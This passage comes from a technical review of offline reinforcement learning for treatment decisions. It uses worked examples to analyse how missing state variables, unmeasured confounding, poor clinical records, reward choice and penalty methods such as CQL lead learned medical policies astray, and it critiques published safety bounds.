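| Policy search, eligible actions | 95.9 | 92.2 | 94.2 | 89.5 |
| Nine-month schedule | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.1 |

Untried actions can't explain BCQ's score of 13.6, because the training data contain plenty of examples of both choices. Of the 30,000 monthly decisions, about 4,500 went against the schedule. BCQ applies a probability threshold to the two choices, and the researchers tried 0 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.2 permits only the scheduled choice and would have scored 68, so the score of 13.6 must come from a threshold of 0, which permits both choices every month.

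A likelier cause is that the state omits the starting diameter, which the final reward depends on. Suppose two tumours both measure 45 mm at the end. One started at 60 mm and shrank by 15, and the other started at 40 mm and grew by 5. The regression has no input that distinguishes these patients, so it predicts the average reward, about 5, for both. BCQ and FQI both bootstrap, meaning they compute the targets for earlier months from their own estimates for later ones. The 5 therefore replaces the 15 that the first patient's treatment achieved. Policy search instead adds up each patient's own rewards, so it still credits the 15 to the treatments that led to it.

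Liu and colleagues also give a small example in which this mixing leads to the wrong choice. A patient has three options, worth 0, −2 and −5 on average. The second is the risky operation from an earlier section. The first and third lead to the same recorded state, but the final reward still depends on which of them the patient had. If doctors choose these two equally often, the shared state has an estimated value of −2.5. Without discounting, a bootstrapping method gives both options that value and picks the operation, even if all three options have thousands of examples. Averaging the recorded returns separately for each option gives 0, −2 and −5, which leads to the right choice.

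The simulator results don't isolate the effect of the missing variables, because the second version changed the reward as well as the state. Choosing the best saved policy also recovered much of the loss, so the way the final policy is chosen matters too. BCQ did nearly as well as policy search when it used estimated probabilities of the doctor's actions. With a complete state, PQL did better than policy search.

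A pole-balancing test supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues removed the pole's rotation speed from the state, so the state no longer showed whether a tilted pole was falling or coming back up. PQL's estimated score fell from 24 to 5, while eligible-action policy search fell from 88 to 76. But PQL did badly even with the full state, since its score of 24 was below the recorded player's 41.

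Medical data sets also often leave out the time between measurements. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedGym* that a model that predicts the next state from only the current state and action can't distinguish a change over one hour from a change over eight. Suppose two drugs both lower lactate by 0.2 mmol/L per hour, but doctors recheck patients after two hours on the first drug and six hours on the second. The records then show falls of 0.4 and 1.2 mmol/L, and the second drug looks three times as effective. Wang and colleagues built simulators of sepsis and low blood pressure that take the elapsed time as an input, and report that the timing of decisions materially affects how well policies perform.

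### When sicker patients get the drug

In the tumour simulator, the missing information never influenced the treatment, because the simulated doctor chose treatments by date or at random. Real doctors notice and act on signs that the records omit, such as a grey face or confused speech. A factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the data is called an *unmeasured confounder*.

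For example, suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half of them look unwell to their doctors. A drug raises each patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the doctors give it mostly to the patients who look unwell.

| Appearance (not recorded) | Treatment | Patients | Survival | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwell | Drug | 400 | 60% | 240 |
| Unwell | No drug | 100 | 50% | 50 |
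| Well | Drug | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Well | No drug | 400 | 85% | 340 |

In the records, 335 of the 500 patients who received the drug survived (67 per cent), and 390 of the 500 who didn't receive it survived (78 per cent). FQI therefore learns never to give the drug. Under that policy, 67.5 per cent of patients would survive, compared with 72.5 per cent under the doctors' decisions and 77.5 per cent if everyone received the drug.

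No count or probability threshold prevents this mistake, because each choice has 500 examples and a probability of 50 per cent. More data make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The standard error of the apparent 11-point harm falls from about 3 points with 1,000 patients to 0.3 points with 100,000.

Off-policy evaluation makes the same error. Fitted Q evaluation estimates a survival rate of 78 per cent for the no-drug policy, and so does importance sampling, which counts each untreated patient twice and ignores the rest. Testing on held-out patients doesn't help, because their doctors also reacted to how they looked. Policy search has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues explicitly assume that, given the recorded state, the doctor's choice carries no further information about what would happen to the patient. Decision Points RL defers to doctors when the evidence is thin, but the evidence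 here is ample, so it would recommend withholding the drug because 78 per cent is above the overall average of 72.5 per cent.

If nurses had recorded how patients looked, the data would show a benefit of 10 points in both groups. Without that record, a trial that assigned the drug at random would reveal the benefit, because the patients' appearance could not influence who received it.

### When the recorded decisions are poor

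The constraint permits actions recorded in similar states, whether or not they were good choices. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, say that doctors prescribe something other than the best treatment for reasons including patients' preferences, poor communication, lack of time, inexperience and conflicting trial results. In some records, inferior treatments outnumber the best ones.

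In the earlier example of doctors who routinely overdose some group of patients, suppose the two recorded doses are worth −4 and −2, while a much lower dose would be worth 1. Constrained FQI picks the dose worth −2, which is better than the doctors' average but still harms the patient.

A count threshold can also preserve a common mistake by excluding rarely tried alternatives. Suppose 500 patients received the usual treatment and 70 per cent survived, while five received an alternative and all survived. A threshold of ten excludes the alternative. This is reasonable, because five patients given the usual treatment would all survive about 17 per cent of the time. But the threshold would exclude the alternative however poor the usual treatment was, and the batch alone can't show whether the alternative is better.

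### When the reward leaves something out

FQI maximises the reward it is given, and the constraint limits only which actions it can use. Suppose the reward is 1 for every hour in which a patient's blood pressure is on target. A strong dose of a drug keeps the pressure on target for ten hours but injures the kidneys of 30 per cent of patients. A moderate dose keeps it there for eight hours and injures 5 per cent. If a kidney injury is as bad as losing 20 good hours, the strong dose is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the moderate dose 8 − 1 = 7. Doctors use both doses often, so both are permitted, and the algorithm chooses the strong one because the reward counts only hours on target. Better value estimates would only make that choice more reliable. Off-policy evaluation uses the same reward, so it also ranks the strong dose higher.

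Choosing a reward is difficult in sepsis research. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) write that early studies penalised only death, while many recent ones use the SOFA score, which adds up the degree of failure in six organ systems. They point out that optimising this score doesn't ensure that a patient is safe at every moment, and that the score omits some readily available measurements.

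Their own reward, one divided by the SOFA score, has a similar problem. Lowering the score from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, but lowering it from 12 to 6 raises the reward by only 0.08. For the sickest patients, the differences between good and bad treatments may therefore be smaller than the errors in the estimates.

### New actions that lead to recorded states

The constraint can also exclude the best action because nobody tried it in similar states. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* reduces this problem by valuing moves between recorded states, as mentioned earlier. Its update is

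Q(s, s′) ← (1 − α) Q(s, s′) + α [r(s, s′) + γ max Q(s′, s″)]

The maximum is over recorded states s″ that are *reachable* from s′, meaning that some action leads from s′ to s″ with certainty, whether or not the batch contains that action.

The paper illustrates the gain with a maze on a 10 by 10 grid and four recorded trajectories. The learner is given the rule that it can move to any neighbouring square. The tabular batch-constrained method reaches the goal from only 11 of the 57 recorded squares, no better than imitation, because few squares have more than one recorded move. The state-constrained method reaches it from all 57. The paper also proves that, for deterministic problems, the state-constrained policy is never worse than the batch-constrained one.

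Outside a maze, a program usually has to learn which states are reachable. StaCQ, the neural-network version, trains one model to predict the action that leads from one state to another, and a second to predict where an action leads. To test whether a recorded state is reachable, it uses the first model to predict an action and the second to predict the result. If that result is close enough to the recorded state, StaCQ accepts the move.

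On nine of the D4RL data sets of robot movements, StaCQ averaged 90, compared with 67 for BCQ and 77 for IQL. In the six D4RL mazes, StaCQ averaged 52, BCQ 19 and IQL 63. IQL's lead in the mazes is surprising, because joining parts of different trajectories should be a strength of StaCQ's state constraint. The paper suggests that IQL did better because of how it derives a policy from its values. StaCQ's results also varied widely between runs in four of the six mazes.

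This approach moves the extrapolation from the Q-function to the models, which learn from the same batch. Suppose doses of 1 and 2 mg raised blood pressure by 5 and 10 mmHg, and the target is a rise of 20 mmHg. The first model outputs 4 mg, and the second predicts that this dose will reach the target, because both have learned the same straight line. If 4 mg disturbs the heart's rhythm, neither model was trained on data that would show it.

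The assumptions are also hard to meet in medicine. The theory requires every action to have a single, predictable outcome, but the same dose affects similar patients differently. It also requires the reward to depend only on the current and next states, so the next state would have to include every side effect that matters.

### Lowering the values of unusual actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the density-constrained method from earlier sections, forbids nothing. It adds a penalty to the regression so that actions rare in the data get lower values. Following the description by Nambiar and colleagues, and leaving out a term that only keeps μ spread out, it looks for the Q-function that minimises

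α · [average Q over actions drawn from μ − average Q over recorded actions] + ½ · average squared error

The squared error is the usual distance from the targets. The distribution μ gives more weight to actions with high current estimates, and α sets the strength of the penalty. To see its effect, consider a single state in which action a has the target y(a) and makes up a share b(a) of the recorded decisions. Setting the derivative to zero gives

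Q(a) = y(a) − α [μ(a)/b(a) − 1]

The penalty lowers the estimated value of actions that are more likely under μ than in the records, and raises the value of those that are less likely. If an action is missing from the records, no squared-error term counteracts the penalty. In a table, the penalty would push that action's value down without limit, while in a neural network the size of the fall depends on how the network generalises.

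This penalty explains why CQL failed on Sharma and colleagues' ten-action problem, which has one best action, one common but mediocre action and eight disastrous ones. CQL chooses the mediocre action when the penalty is strong and a disastrous one when it is weak.

In a made-up version with 200 patients, 174 received the mediocre treatment, which is worth 1, and ten received the best, which is worth 2. Each of the eight risky treatments went to two patients. A risky treatment is worth 8 one time in five and −10 otherwise, which averages −6.4. There is a 28 per cent chance that at least one of them succeeded in both of its patients, which gives it an estimate of 8. To keep the arithmetic simple, μ gives all ten treatments the same weight.

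| Penalty strength α | Mediocre | Best | Lucky risky treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | risky |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 1.50 | 3.50 | risky |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 1.30 | 1.70 | risky |
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.00 | −1.00 | mediocre |

The choice switches from the lucky, risky treatment to the common, mediocre one at about α = 0.71, and the best treatment is never chosen. The best treatment also loses under any μ that gives more weight to treatments with higher estimates, as CQL's does, because a penalty strong enough to rule out the lucky treatment also pushes the best one below the common one.

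A count threshold of five solves this example because it excludes all eight risky treatments and compares the other two purely by value. But it would also exclude the best treatment if only two patients had received it.

Nambiar and colleagues try to reduce CQL's preference for common treatments by resampling the data. They draw fewer transitions with common actions and repeat those with rare ones, which weakens the penalty on the rare actions. On diabetes and sepsis records, they report that CQL had better estimated outcomes than standard care and an ordinary Q-learning method, and that resampling improved them further. But repeating a record adds no information. In the example with 200 patients, resampling until all ten treatments were equally common would remove the penalty, and the policy would choose the risky treatment that had good results by luck.

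CQL works best when rare actions tend to be dangerous and common actions are good. Someone also has to choose α without trying out the policies, which is as hard as choosing a threshold.

### Limits on states and explicit safety costs

Yan and colleagues argue that CQL controls only the actions, so a series of fairly ordinary actions can still lead a patient into a state unlike any in the records. Their method, offline guarded safe reinforcement learning, first learns a model of how patients change from one measurement to the next. It then searches for the policy with the highest reward in that model, subject to two kinds of limit:

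- A classifier, the *guardian*, labels each combination of state and action as inside or outside the recorded region. The policy may spend only a limited part of its time outside.
- Safety costs count violations of medical limits. For sepsis, oxygen saturation should be at least 92 per cent and urine output at least 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

The action constraint allows a policy to repeat harmful behaviour that is common in the data, and the safety costs address this. If doctors often let oxygen saturation fall too low, the constraint allows the policy to do the same, but the policy incurs a safety cost.

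The researchers tested the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis. The state had 13 variables, and the actions were continuous doses of fluids and vasopressors. They also added the guardian to conservative Q-learning (CQL).

| Method | Guardian | Safety costs | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | No | No | 79% | 4.9% |
| CQL | Yes | No | 91% | 5.5% |
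| Model-based | No | No | almost 0% | not available |
| Model-based | No | Yes | almost 0% | not available |
| Model-based | Yes | No | 57% | 2.3% |
| Model-based | Yes | Yes | 55% | 1.4% |
| Clinicians | – | – | – | 6.3% |

Safety costs alone didn't keep the policy near the data. Without the guardian, the model-based policies almost never agreed with clinicians, presumably because they exploited errors in the learned model. Adding the guardian to CQL brought its actions closer to clinicians' but slightly raised estimated mortality.

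The full method's estimated mortality is 78 per cent below that of the clinicians. No patient received the treatments the method chose, and such a large effect from adjusting fluids and vasopressors is hard to believe. The clinicians' mortality of 6.3 per cent is also far below the 19 per cent who died within 90 days in the sepsis study described earlier. Both studies drew on the same database, so they evidently measure mortality differently. If doctors gave more vasopressors to patients who looked worse in unrecorded ways, the learned model contains the same confounding as the data.

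Yan and colleagues prove that a policy within the limits is safe and nearly optimal with high probability, but the proof requires an accurate model. One error term in their bound is proportional to

√(ln(1/δ) / (N h^(2n+m)))

Here N is the number of transitions, h is the width of the neighbourhood used for averaging, n and m are the numbers of state and action variables, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 13 state variables and two actions, the exponent is 28. The data contain at most about 340,000 transitions, so for h = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 the term is about 49. It would have to be far below 1 to be useful.

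The condition for the guardian also looks too weak. For a failure probability of 5 per cent and a margin of 0.01 in the share of records that the region may leave out, the published formula requires only 13 records, which can't outline a region in 15 dimensions. The usual inequality squares the margin instead of the number of records and would require about 15,000. The proof also applies to a classifier built from polynomials, while the experiments used a kernel method.

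The safety limits apply to an average over patients. A limit of one unsafe hour per patient permits a policy under which 90 of 100 patients have no unsafe hours and the other ten have ten each. To protect those ten, a hospital would need a separate limit for each group of patients it can identify.

The two kinds of limit can also conflict. If every recorded treatment for some group of patients leads to dangerously low oxygen, no policy can both stay within the records and keep those patients safe. A search that enforces both limits strictly then has no solution, and doctors have to decide which limit to relax. Constrained FQI would instead return the least harmful recorded treatment without any warning.
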